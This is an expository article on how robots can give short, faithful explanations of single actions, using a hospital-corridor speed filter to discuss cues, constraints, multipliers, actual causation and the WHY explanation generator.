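# Short Explanations of Single Robot Actions: Sensory Cues, Predicted Outcomes and Active Constraints

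## What an explanation of a single robot action contains

An explanation of a single robot action is a short answer to someone who has just seen a robot stop, turn or refuse and wants to know why. The subject belongs to explainable robotics, the part of robotics research that tries to make a robot's behaviour understandable to the people around it. Much of that research deals with whole plans, as Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, note in their review of the field. A single action calls for something shorter. A finished example, from a robot driving down a hospital corridor, might read:

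> "I slowed to 0.4 m/s because a person is 1.8 m ahead and my distance rule caps my speed; I will resume full speed when they are 3 m away."

The person 1.8 m ahead is the *sensory cue*, a specific thing the robot sensed, cited as a reason for the action. The distance rule is a *constraint*, a rule or limit that the action must respect. It is *active* because the robot is driving at 0.4 m/s, exactly the speed the rule allows at 1.8 m. The robot probably has a dozen other constraints, such as limits on tilt or battery charge, but a sentence about any of them would be true but irrelevant to this action. The last clause gives the condition that would change the action, so the listener knows what to wait for. Anyone can check it by stepping back to 3 m and watching the robot.

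The example lacks a *predicted outcome*, meaning what the robot expected to follow from its action or from an alternative. A prediction such as "at full speed I could not stop in time if they stepped toward me" would fit straight after the cue. Whether it belongs there depends on whether the robot made a prediction when it acted. A robot that sets its speed from distance by a fixed rule makes none, because the engineer did the predicting when writing the rule. If the robot instead simulates several speeds and picks the best one, its explanation can report what it predicted.

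A cue, outcome or constraint is *decisive* if removing it would have changed the action. If a robot slows to 0.4 m/s near a person, but a wet floor would have limited it to that speed anyway, the person's presence was not decisive.

### From sensing to action

Perception software turns raw readings from cameras and laser scanners into estimates, such as "person, 1.8 m, straight ahead". A *policy*, which is a programmed or learned procedure for turning observations into actions, then outputs a command such as "drive forward at 1 m/s". On some robots, a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors checks the command against the safety constraints and makes the smallest change needed to satisfy them. In this example, it cuts the speed from 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The motors carry out the resulting command, and the loop starts again a fraction of a second later.

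The order matters when explaining the action because, if the filter reduced the robot's speed, an explanation based only on the policy would describe the wrong component.

Some newer robots instead run a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes images and text and outputs robot actions. According to *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing such models, older autonomous systems split perception, planning and control into modules, whereas a VLA encodes the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into one shared representation. An engineer may therefore be unable to read off "person, 1.8 m" or "distance rule" anywhere in the network. A related family, world-action models, predicts future observations together with the action, according to *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026). These models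 do contain a predicted outcome, though usually as compressed video rather than a sentence. Some VLAs also write text, called a *reasoning trace*, before or alongside the action. Experiments are needed to tell whether the action depends on this text, and so whether the text can serve as an explanation.

### One stop, three readers

Suppose the person keeps walking toward the robot, and the robot halts with 0.9 m between them. The distance rule allows no forward movement at 1 m or less. Three people might ask why the robot stopped, and each has a different decision to make.

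The operator, who supervises the robot during a shift, must choose whether to wait, override the stop or clear the way. The kind of obstacle matters more to this choice than its distance. If the explanation is "Stopped for a person 0.9 m ahead; I will move when they are more than 1 m away", the operator should wait. A pallet at the same distance would need a different response because it will not move on its own.

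An engineer investigating the same stop needs to know whether a component is faulty, and which one. A useful explanation would be: "Safety filter cut the policy's command from 1 m/s to 0; laser scanner put the person at 0.9 m, camera at 1.6 m." The stop was correct, but the 70 cm disagreement between the sensors reveals a fault. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, illustrate the general point with a robot that drops an object. Whether the gripper slipped or the robot let go because it misheard an instruction, the drop can look the same from outside, and only an account of what the system was attempting distinguishes the two cases.

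The end-user, here the person in the corridor, must judge whether to rely on the robot or step aside. "I have stopped because you are close, and I will stay still until you have passed" is enough for that decision. Few people can judge 0.9 m by eye, and this person does not need to know about the filter.

This division by decision is more a design argument than an empirical finding. The closest data come from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who were shown videos and written reports of household robots. Novices asked more often about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people with more experience asked more often how the robot would handle difficulties or how it made decisions. That fits the idea that readers differ, but only four participants had ever programmed a robot,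 and all of them answered an online questionnaire rather than encountering a robot in person.

### Useful, plausible and faithful

An explanation is *useful* if it improves the reader's decisions, predictions or repairs. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it identifies what actually produced the action. It is *actionable* if it shows what the reader should do or change next, which is one common way of being useful.

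In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausible from faithful explanations of language software and argued that confusing the two is dangerous. One of their examples is a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations people wrote. Its output tends to sound right because it learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing guarantees that the output reflects how the system made its decision.

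An explanation of a robot's action can be plausible but unfaithful. If a robot stops because its wireless link has dropped, and a visitor happens to be standing in front of it, "I stopped to let you pass" would satisfy almost anyone. But the visitor did not cause the stop, and the explanation is useless because the robot will stay where it is after the visitor steps aside.

Now suppose sunlight on a polished floor produces a false reading, and the robot explains, "I stopped for an obstacle 0.7 m ahead". The bystander can see that the corridor is empty and will not believe it. The explanation is still faithful, because the robot did stop in response to that reading, and it is useful to an engineer. A faithful explanation can therefore report a bad reason. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu, a researcher on explanation methods, in which faithfulness concerns how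 the model reached its decision, independent of the correct argument for solving the task.

Faithful explanations can fail to be useful simply by reaching the wrong person. "The safety filter returned zero velocity" does nothing for a visitor.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to what caused the action. Suppose a robot's learned policy slows it down near tall dark shapes because the staff in its training videos wore dark uniforms. Nurses who hear "I slow down for people" will predict the robot's behavior correctly on most days. They will be wrong when someone walks past in a white coat and the robot doesn't slow down, which is when the prediction matters most.

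### Foils, and choosing among true causes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews work in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. Its main finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "why P?" nearly always means "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the *foil*, the thing the person expected or would have preferred.

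Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door. "She was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't switch on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, if our stopped robot says "A person is 0.9 m ahead", that answers someone who expected it to keep driving, but not someone who expected it to steer around the person, since the person is equally a reason to do that. That listener needs "the gap on your left is narrower than I am". The philosopher Peter Lipton, on whom Miller draws, states this requirement as a difference condition, under which an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

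This makes explaining easier, because the answer can skip everything the two cases share. *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a robot that had taken a detour began its explanation with "I didn't go straight to the caddy table" and added that something was on the floor ahead. The explanation contained little besides the foil (going straight to the table) and the cue (something on the floor).

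People tend not to state the foil. Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected included a contrast. Miller suggests reading "why P?" by default as "why P rather than what normally happens?" He also reports an opposing view from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil, that people ask these out of curiosity, and that a proper answer traces an unbroken causal chain. They may well be right about curiosity, but someone startled by a robot that has suddenly stopped was expecting something else, and for that person the contrastive reading seems safer.

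A foil also requires more of the robot's software. Marfil and colleagues place "Why did you do this instead of that?" on the top rung of a ladder of causal questions, above "What are you going to do?", because answering it means working out what would have happened under the other action. This is hard to do without predicting outcomes.

Even with the foil settled, too many true causes remain. The person was close, the rule was in force, the brakes worked, and someone sent the robot down this corridor during visiting hours. In Miller's survey, a story of a car accident only a few paragraphs long contains a chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes. People mention only a handful of these, and they favour the abnormal ones. They prefer to explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by "faulty seals" rather than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed both,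 but oxygen is present at every launch.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the rules that lead speakers to make this choice. Under his maxims of conversation, a cooperative speaker says only what they believe and have evidence for, gives as much information as the exchange needs and no more, stays relevant, and is clear and brief. An explanation that follows these maxims leaves out invented causes because they are untrue, and most real causes because the listener doesn't need them. Han and colleagues apply the maxims on quantity and clarity to robots, and argue that a list of every low-level action would be far too wordy.

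Which parts of an explanation to keep depends on what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about a man charged with assault and then explained the assault to a partner. They left out what they believed the partner had already heard and chose an unusual fact the partner did not know. Similarly, the visitor in the corridor already knows that she is in the robot's way, but she does not know the rule. An operator watching a status screen elsewhere in the building may know the rule and lack only the cue.

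Miller also reports a study by Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they named all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete best helped people understand the system correctly. Those that were sound but incomplete were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. A one-sentence explanation of a robot's action is at best sound but incomplete. The result may not carry over to robots, since people choosing songs have more time than people standing in front of a machine, but it is a good reason to let the listener ask a second question.

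### Must the sentence match the machine?

Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot's explanation must represent how the system actually came to act, what purpose the action served, and which norms the system took into account. An explanation implies conditional claims about what the robot does and when, and people plan their own actions around those claims. They describe a robot with a low battery that stays still rather than risk hitting a child who is blocking its charging station. If the explanation does not mention the child, the robot seems to be failing to recharge. By the same standard, they write, a robot that says "I'm just trying to help" is being "crass and manipulative" if its system contains no representation of helping. They concede that nobody in a hospital room can wait for a full audit of the software, but they do not think the need for speed justifies a slogan unconnected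 to the robot's design.

The opposing view is that a simplified story can serve a lay reader better. *Rationalization* (2017) hypothesised that explanations modelled on what a human would have said in the robot's place will be more accessible to people without technical background, and will leave them more trusting or satisfied, even if they do not accurately reflect the decision process. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) developed the idea by recording people explaining their moves aloud as they played the arcade game *Frogger*, then training a network to turn the game's state and an action into a similar remark. The method is fast, but they accept that deeper technical explanations may have to supplement it. They do not claim that the remarks reflect how a system playing the game chose its action. A learning program can play *Frogger* well from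 a limited window around the frog, but in one of their two designs the generator read the whole board, so its remarks could cite a truck that the player program never had as input.

Miller gives this side some support, saying that if the aim is to win trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause. He adds that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the listener, who wanted to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg are more critical in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

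Much of this dispute disappears if we distinguish omitting causes from stating false ones. "I have stopped because you are close" is faithful even though it omits the scanner, the filter and the threshold. Leaving out such details provides most of the accessibility that Ehsan and colleagues want, without making the explanation false. Their evidence also comes from a game, where no bystander has to decide whether to step in front of the agent.

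Explaining a robot's action is hard when nobody can easily identify the decisive cause, as with many VLAs. A language model will still produce a fluent answer on request, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the robot's logs it may confabulate one. In the case of the dropped wireless link, a vaguer sentence, such as "I have stopped and cannot tell you why; please call staff", would be unsatisfying but would get the visitor moving again.

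## Theory: what makes a cue, an outcome or a constraint a reason for the action

Checking whether a cue, a predicted outcome or a constraint was decisive takes some description of how the robot chooses, and control engineers often write the choice as an optimisation problem:

> choose the action a that minimises J(x, a), subject to gᵢ(x, a) ≤ 0 for every constraint i

Here x is the state of the world as the robot senses it, and J is the function the robot minimises, with lower values for actions that serve the task better. Each gᵢ is positive when an action breaks constraint i. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) uses this form to explain model predictive control, in which a controller simulates the near future, optimises a sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then repeats the process.

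A cue is a reason for the action if changing that part of x and solving again changes the action. A constraint is a reason if deleting it and solving again changes the action. A predicted outcome is a reason if it differs from what the robot predicted for the foil and that difference determined the choice.

Many robots, including those controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), do not solve an optimization problem when they act. An engineer can fit a cost function to such a robot's behaviour afterwards, but the result is only a model of that behaviour and may be wrong. The cue test still makes sense for a VLA, but it must be run on the network itself.

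### A speed filter

The hospital robot that slowed to 0.4 m/s gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. Its policy asks for 1.0 m/s, and its safety filter picks the speed v that solves

> minimise ½(v − 1.0)², subject to v ≤ 0.5(d − 1.0)

where d is the distance to the person in metres. With the person at 1.8 m, the cap is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 m/s. The cost keeps falling as v rises towards 1.0, so the filter settles on the cap. At 3.0 m the cap reaches 1.0 m/s and the robot gets its full speed back. (Closer than 1 m the formula turns negative, which would send the robot backwards, so a robot that should simply stand still needs a cap that never drops below zero.)

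Real filters have the same form. The one in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) also minimises the squared difference between the safe command and the controller's original command. Its constraint comes from a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter forbids any command that would shrink h too fast for its current size. For example, if h = d − 1.0, the filter might let h shrink by at most half its value per second. When the person stands still, d shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 1.0). The robot then slows as it approaches the 1 m margin and never crosses it.

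By these tests, both the distance and the rule are decisive. If the person were 2.0 m away, the speed would rise to 0.5 m/s, and without the rule the robot would drive at 1.0 m/s. The word "person" might not be decisive. If the rule covers obstacles of every kind, a pallet at 1.8 m would slow the robot just as much, so the fact that the obstacle was a person played no part in slowing it. The word would still help an operator decide whether to wait.

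In other robots the category does matter. Ravichandran and colleagues use a vision-language model to write constraints from camera images, so a wet-floor sign produces a rule to stay off the floor around it. If the sign is removed, the constraint is removed too. An explanation that mentions only the rule is faithful, but it leaves out the sign, which someone would need to know about to understand where the rule came from.

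The ingredient an answer needs depends on the foil. The answer to "Why not 1.0 m/s?" must cite a constraint, since that speed breaks the distance rule. The answer to "Why not 0.3 m/s, to be on the safe side?" is that 0.4 m/s is closer to the policy's output of 1.0 m/s. A speed of 0.3 m/s satisfies the rule, but the penalty for deviating from that output is ½(0.7)² = 0.245, compared with 0.18 at 0.4 m/s.

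The clause "I will resume full speed when they are 3 m away" also corresponds to a boundary in the mathematics. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) divides the possible states into regions, each with its own set of active constraints. The corridor has two such regions, one where the distance rule limits the robot and one where it doesn't, and they meet at 3.0 m.

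### Active constraints and their multipliers

In this notation, an active constraint is one with gᵢ = 0. Its *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, measures how fast the cost would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. At 0.4 m/s the slope of the cost ½(v − 1.0)² is v − 1.0 = −0.6, so λ = 0.6. Raising the cap from 0.40 to 0.41 m/s lowers the cost from 0.18 to 0.17405, a fall of roughly 0.6 × 0.01. An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, because loosening it slightly does not lower the cost.

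Multipliers are convenient for explanation because many solvers return them with the solution. Naagarajan and colleagues take the constraint with the largest multiplier, relative to a threshold calibrated for each variable, as the likely reason for an action. They then check this by solving again without that constraint. *Explainable LP-MPC* (2025) uses multipliers, under the name "shadow prices", to show chemical plant operators why a controller is, for instance, cutting steam.

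A large multiplier is weaker evidence than it looks, because its size depends on how the constraint is scaled. Writing the distance rule as 2v ≤ d − 1.0 lowers the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.3, though the robot behaves identically. Comparing multipliers across constraints therefore requires a common scale. *Explainable LP-MPC* favours the scaling that most consistently gave results that "made engineering sense", which is a test of plausibility. A multiplier also describes the effect of small changes only. Deleting the distance rule lets the robot go 0.6 m/s faster, which at a rate of 0.6 should lower the objective by 0.36, but the actual reduction is 0.18.

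A constraint can be active without affecting the action. With the person at exactly 3.0 m, the cap equals the speed the policy would choose without it. The constraint is active, but its multiplier is zero and deleting the rule changes nothing. The tutorial *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming* (2025) calls such constraints *weakly active*. Naming the person in the explanation would be a mistake, because the robot would drive the same way in an empty corridor.

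The reverse can happen when a robot chooses between separate routes. Suppose the robot waits behind the person because the gap on their left is too narrow for it. While it stands still, it does not meet the gap-width limit exactly, so the solver's list of active constraints would omit that limit. Yet if the limit were removed, the planner would send the robot around the person. The speed filter cannot behave this way because its problem is convex, meaning roughly that the allowed speeds form one unbroken range and the function it minimizes has a single valley. For robots with several routes, "active" has to include a constraint that has ruled out an alternative.

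A yes/no veto has no multiplier. If a rule forbids the robot to enter a room while a red lamp is lit, there is no slightly looser version of the rule to compare. An engineer could code the veto as a cap of 0 m/s at the door, and the speed filter would then give a multiplier of 1.0, but that number would measure the benefit of letting the robot creep into the room very slowly, which is not what the rule was written to address. Preferences that enter the cost function as penalties have no multipliers either. Naagarajan and colleagues' greenhouse controller treats its comfort range of 18 to 26 °C this way. The removal test still works in both cases, because it only requires deleting the veto or penalty and solving again.

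### Two limits at once

If the robot is in a part of the hospital with a speed limit of 0.4 m/s and the person is still 1.8 m away, the filter has two active constraints, the distance rule v ≤ 0.5(d − 1.0) and the zone limit v ≤ 0.4. Neither is decisive in this case, which philosophers call *overdetermination*, because if one is removed, the other still holds the robot at 0.4 m/s. If both were removed, the robot would drive at 1.0 m/s.

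The multipliers no longer help, because the mathematics fixes only their sum, λ₁ + λ₂ = 0.6, with neither negative. A solver might return 0.6 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.3, so an explanation that named the constraint with the larger multiplier would depend on which solution the solver happened to return. *Generic Existence of Unique Lagrange Multipliers in AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) ties uniqueness to linear independence, which requires each active constraint to push in its own direction. In the corridor, both constraints act on the same speed, so the condition fails. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) describes a filter for a robot moving in a plane, where two constraints usually do push in different directions. When both are active, that filter solves two equations for the two multipliers, but in the corridor those equations would be identical.

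Even for a single limit, the rate at which the cost changes now depends on whether the limit is raised or lowered. Raising the zone limit to 0.41 m/s leaves the cost unchanged, since the distance rule still caps the speed at 0.40 m/s. Lowering it to 0.39 m/s raises the cost by about 0.006, which is the same rate as before, 0.6 per m/s.

An exact tie needs the person at exactly 1.8 m, and people do not stand still to the centimetre. These are the speeds, in m/s, around that point:

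| Distance to person | Cap from distance rule | Speed with both limits | Speed without distance rule | Speed without zone limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 m | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.9 m | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3.0 m | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At 1.9 m the zone limit passes the removal test. But an engineer who reads "zone limit" in the log and switches it off will gain only 0.05 m/s, because the distance rule then limits the speed. The log would be more useful if it recorded how much removing each constraint changes the action. Explanations may also switch back and forth near the distance where the two limits are equal, since a few centimetres of noise in the laser scanner can change which constraint is decisive. Naagarajan and colleagues report a related fault in 3.8% of time steps, where a multiplier close to its threshold made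 the explanation alternate between a constraint and an economic reason.

At 1.8 m, the robot should probably say, "Two limits hold me to 0.4 m/s: a person 1.8 m ahead and this zone's speed limit." The original promise to resume full speed at 3 m would now be false, as the last row shows. A visitor wondering whether to step aside only needs to hear, "Stepping aside won't speed me up, because this zone has a limit of 0.4 m/s."

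Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, find the same difficulty in longer plans. If a robot serves both coffee and water, and either would meet its goal of serving a drink, the plan doesn't show which one it served for that purpose. They suggest, as one solution, leaving purpose out of the explanation and stating that both actions resulted in a drink.

### What the theory of actual causation adds

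The removal test is a version of the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), this is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law, and lawyers and philosophers have long known that it struggles with overdetermination. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have been enough to burn down the forest, so under the but-for test neither caused the fire.

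Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001. They describe a situation by variables and equations for how each depends on the others, so one can set a variable by hand and recompute the rest. A fact counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted change of circumstances. The 2001 version permits changes to things that really happened, such as taking away the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

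Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it allows other variables to be held fixed only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of that cause. A minimality clause keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

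In the corridor, either "the person slowed me" or "the zone limit slowed me" is acceptable under the 2001 version, so the robot could give just one to keep its explanation short. The 2015 version treats the person and the zone limit as two parts of a single cause, which takes a longer sentence to state. The longer sentence seems better because listeners won't expect the robot to speed up when only one of the limits is removed.

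*Pre-emption* looks the same to an observer but needs a different answer. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, yet people call Suzy's throw the cause. The 2015 definition gives the same result, provided the model includes which rock hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

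Engineers can easily build a robot with this structure by using two filters in a row instead of one filter with two constraints. The zone limiter cuts the command from 1.0 to 0.4 m/s. The distance filter then receives 0.4, which is within its cap, and passes it on unchanged. The person, the rules and the speed are the same as before, and removing either rule still doesn't change the speed. But this time the distance filter did not change the command. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the zone limit, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, so the zone limit was the cause. A faithful explanation can still mention the distance rule if it presents the rule as a limit that would have applied anyway.

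The verdict therefore depends on which variables the model contains. Similarly, in Halpern's forest fire example, adding variables for how the fire came about turns the lightning from part of a cause into a cause by itself. He regards this as a feature, and writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the "right" one. Choosing the variables for a forest fire therefore takes a good deal of judgement. For a robot, an engineer can at least read the code to see whether it contains one filter or two, but a learned network can't be checked this way.

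The definitions also take a lot of computation to apply. An exact search has to consider which variables to hold fixed, and the number of possible sets doubles with each variable. A dozen constraints give 4,096 subsets, and at 100 ms each, roughly what Naagarajan and colleagues needed for the counterfactual step of an explanation, trying them all would take nearly seven minutes. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) replace the search with random sampling, which can miss a rare dependence.

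Urbaniak and colleagues also cite Chockler and Halpern's method for grading causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. The distance rule scores 1 on its own, but when the zone limit is added, each rule scores ½. A robot could use these scores to decide what to leave out of an explanation, though they would not have helped it choose between two equal limits.

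### True reasons that the robot never computed

In an example from Urbaniak and colleagues, a bank checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. Even with good credit, she would have been rejected without a check. The but-for test therefore counts neither her gender nor her credit as a cause. But the bank never looked at her score, so her gender was the cause. Halpern's approach reaches this result by holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. SHAP, a common method for scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output, tends to rate gender and credit about equally.

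An explanation of the speed filter's action can also cite a true fact that the filter did not use. With the person at 1.8 m and the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, the robot would reach the 1 m margin in 0.8 s. The explanation "I slowed down because I would have been too close to you in 0.8 seconds" would be persuasive but unfaithful, because the filter makes no forecast. It only computes 0.5(d − 1.0), where d is the distance to the person in metres, and compares the result with 1.0.

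The filter does not predict the person's motion, even though its rule, v ≤ 0.5(d − 1.0), can be rearranged to require the robot to stay at least 2 s from the margin at its current speed. That requirement would be a good answer to someone who asks why the rule exists. But while the person is 1.8 m away, the filter sets the robot's speed to 0.4 m/s whether she walks towards it or away from it. If she walked towards it at 1 m/s, then at full speed they would use up the 0.8 m in 0.4 s, and a robot that predicted her motion would slow down further. If she walked away at 1 m/s, the gap would never close, and such a robot could keep its full speed. Anyone who believed the 0.8-second explanation would expect the robot to allow for her walking speed.

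Other controllers act on forecasts. Naagarajan and colleagues describe a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. The controller predicts that sunshine will raise the temperature to 28 °C in three steps, so it starts cooling now. An explanation based only on current readings would miss this reason. One can test whether the predicted violation caused the present command by removing the temperature limit at that future step and solving the control problem again. If the command changes, the predicted violation was a cause. If it doesn't, the violation may still be a cause, because a second limit might be enough to produce the same command.

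An explanation can cite a real forecast but name the wrong constraint. In one of their examples, the generated explanation for switching on the heating at 05:30 is that the greenhouse would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below a "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C. But in their full description of the controller, the hard safety limit is 14 °C, and 18 °C is the edge of the comfort range. A grower deciding whether to override the heating would want to know which of the two limits the temperature was about to cross.

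### Minimal sufficient sets

A but-for test identifies facts that were necessary for the action. An explanation can instead give facts that are *sufficient*, meaning that they guarantee the action whatever else might have been different. A sufficient set is *minimal* if dropping any one of its facts breaks the guarantee. Minimal sufficient sets seem suited to short explanations, since the robot can leave out all other facts.

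In the earlier example of a single filter with both limits, if the foil is full speed, the zone limit alone guarantees that the robot won't drive at 1.0 m/s. The distance rule and a person 1.8 m ahead together guarantee the same thing. Both sets are minimal, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. The robot could choose the shorter one and say, "I am in a 0.4 m/s zone." That is true and faithful, but a listener could reasonably conclude that the robot will speed up at the zone's edge, which it won't if the person is still 1.8 m ahead.

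The set also grows quickly if the foil is vague. Guaranteeing a speed of exactly 0.4 m/s takes more than a limit of 0.4 m/s. The robot must also have enough battery, the floor must be dry, nobody may stand closer than 1.8 m, and no other condition may slow the robot further. Lindner and Olz offer a way to shorten such lists by separating facts that made an action necessary from facts that only made it possible. In one example, a robot passes close to someone and then apologises. The close pass counted as a violation, and this made the apology necessary, because otherwise the robot could have reached its goal without apologising. The working loudspeaker only made the apology possible. By the same test, a robot explaining why it slowed down can mention the person and leave out its working brakes.

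A more serious weakness of sufficiency is that it can pick out a factor that played no part in the decision. In the loan example, Alice's bad credit guaranteed a refusal whatever her gender, so it forms a minimal sufficient set by itself, even though the bank never looked at it. A definition of cause must therefore also take into account how the decision was actually made. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) builds a definition on sufficiency and compares it with Halpern's 2015 version. The two disagree on only one of the paper's examples, about a vote, and Halpern accepts that his own definition gives the wrong answer there.

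Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, automate a search of this kind. They trained a neural network to imitate a solver that controls the flow into a chemical reactor, then looked for a small part of the problem description that, fed to the network alone, leaves its output nearly unchanged. For the first flow setting in their test case, the limit on increasing the flow scored 0.90 and the limit on decreasing it scored 0.85, although only the limit on decreasing it was active. Slightly loosening an inactive limit would not change the solver's answer, so the ranking probably reflects how the network makes its predictions. That is the right thing to explain if the network controls the valve, but if the solver controls it, the explanation describes an imitation of the controller.

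None of these tests can show whether an explanation helps anyone. Naagarajan and colleagues asked four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists to rate their explanations, and the average rating for usefulness was 3.08 out of 5. The raters agreed little, and the researchers did not study whether operators make better decisions with the explanations, leaving that to future work. Solving the speed problem again can establish that two limits held the robot to 0.4 m/s, but researchers would have to watch visitors to find out whether they step aside anyway.

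## Built systems: explanations assembled from the robot's own decision procedure

Few robots decide as simply as the speed filter in the hospital corridor. A working robot may combine vetoes, votes and forecasts in one decision, and explaining that decision requires software that turns them into a sentence. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) reviewed explanation generators published since 2015. They concluded that these systems still do not cover the full behaviour of an autonomous robot, and that the field lacks a robust way to assess them. The ten questions on their checklist for judging papers include whether a paper prints its explanations and whether it has any method of evaluating them, but not whether an explanation matches the computation that chose the action.

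An explanation assembled from the robot's own decision data is more likely to be accurate than one invented afterwards. It loses this advantage wherever the software that writes the explanation does a different calculation from the software that picks the action.

### Vetoes and votes

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes an explanation generator for SemaFORR, a program that steers a robot through a building without a map. SemaFORR first applies three rules in a fixed order. One sends the robot straight to its target if nothing is in the way, and the other two veto moves, such as any that would bring it too close to an obstacle. If several moves remain, eleven small procedures called "Advisors" rate each move from 0 to 10. Each Advisor represents one preference, such as getting closer to the target. The robot makes the move with the highest total.

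When the rules determine the action, the explanation is easy to write because the software reads the constraint that ruled out the alternatives directly from the list of vetoes. For example, if the obstacle rule has vetoed every forward move, WHY produces "I decided to wait because there's not enough room to move forward."

Votes are harder to put into words, because an Advisor that gives 10 to every move has expressed no preference. WHY therefore rescales each rating into what Korpan and colleagues call *t-support*:

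> tᵢₖ = (cᵢₖ − c̄ᵢ) / σᵢ

Here cᵢₖ is Advisor i's rating of move k, c̄ᵢ is that Advisor's average rating over all the available moves, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its ratings. WHY turns a value above 1.5 into "really want", a value between 0.75 and 1.5 into "want", and one between −1.5 and −0.75 into "don't want". It leaves out Advisors whose t-support lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The paper works through an example with four Advisors and four moves:

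| Advisor's preference | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | t-support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Get far from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The robot chooses move 4, which is 1.6 m forward. The explanation begins with "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been", followed by the decision to "move forward a lot" and the reason, "because I want to get close to our target".

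Move 4 beat move 3 by one point, and the obstacle Advisor rated it exactly one point higher than move 3. Without that Advisor, the two moves would tie at 12 and SemaFORR would choose between them at random. But the explanation doesn't mention obstacles, because the Advisor's rescaled rating of 0.71 falls just short of the cut-off. The robot chooses its move by raw ratings, while WHY chooses its wording by rescaled ones, so an Advisor can decide the move and still be left out of the explanation. The explanation is right to mention the target Advisor, since without it move 3 would win by 20 points to 12.

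Explanations can also omit vetoes. Suppose the obstacle rule vetoes the longest forward move and the Advisors then choose the next longest. WHY's answer to "Why did you do that?" will list only Advisors. The veto appears only if the person states the foil by asking why the robot didn't go further.

WHY can also report how sure the robot is. It computes 2p(1 − p), where p is the chosen move's total as a share of the maximum possible. In the example, p is 22/40, so the result is 0.495, close to the maximum of 0.5, and WHY reports "my reasons conflict". The Advisors' ratings do conflict in this case, but WHY would use the same phrase if all four Advisors had given the move the same rating of 5, because p would then be 0.5.

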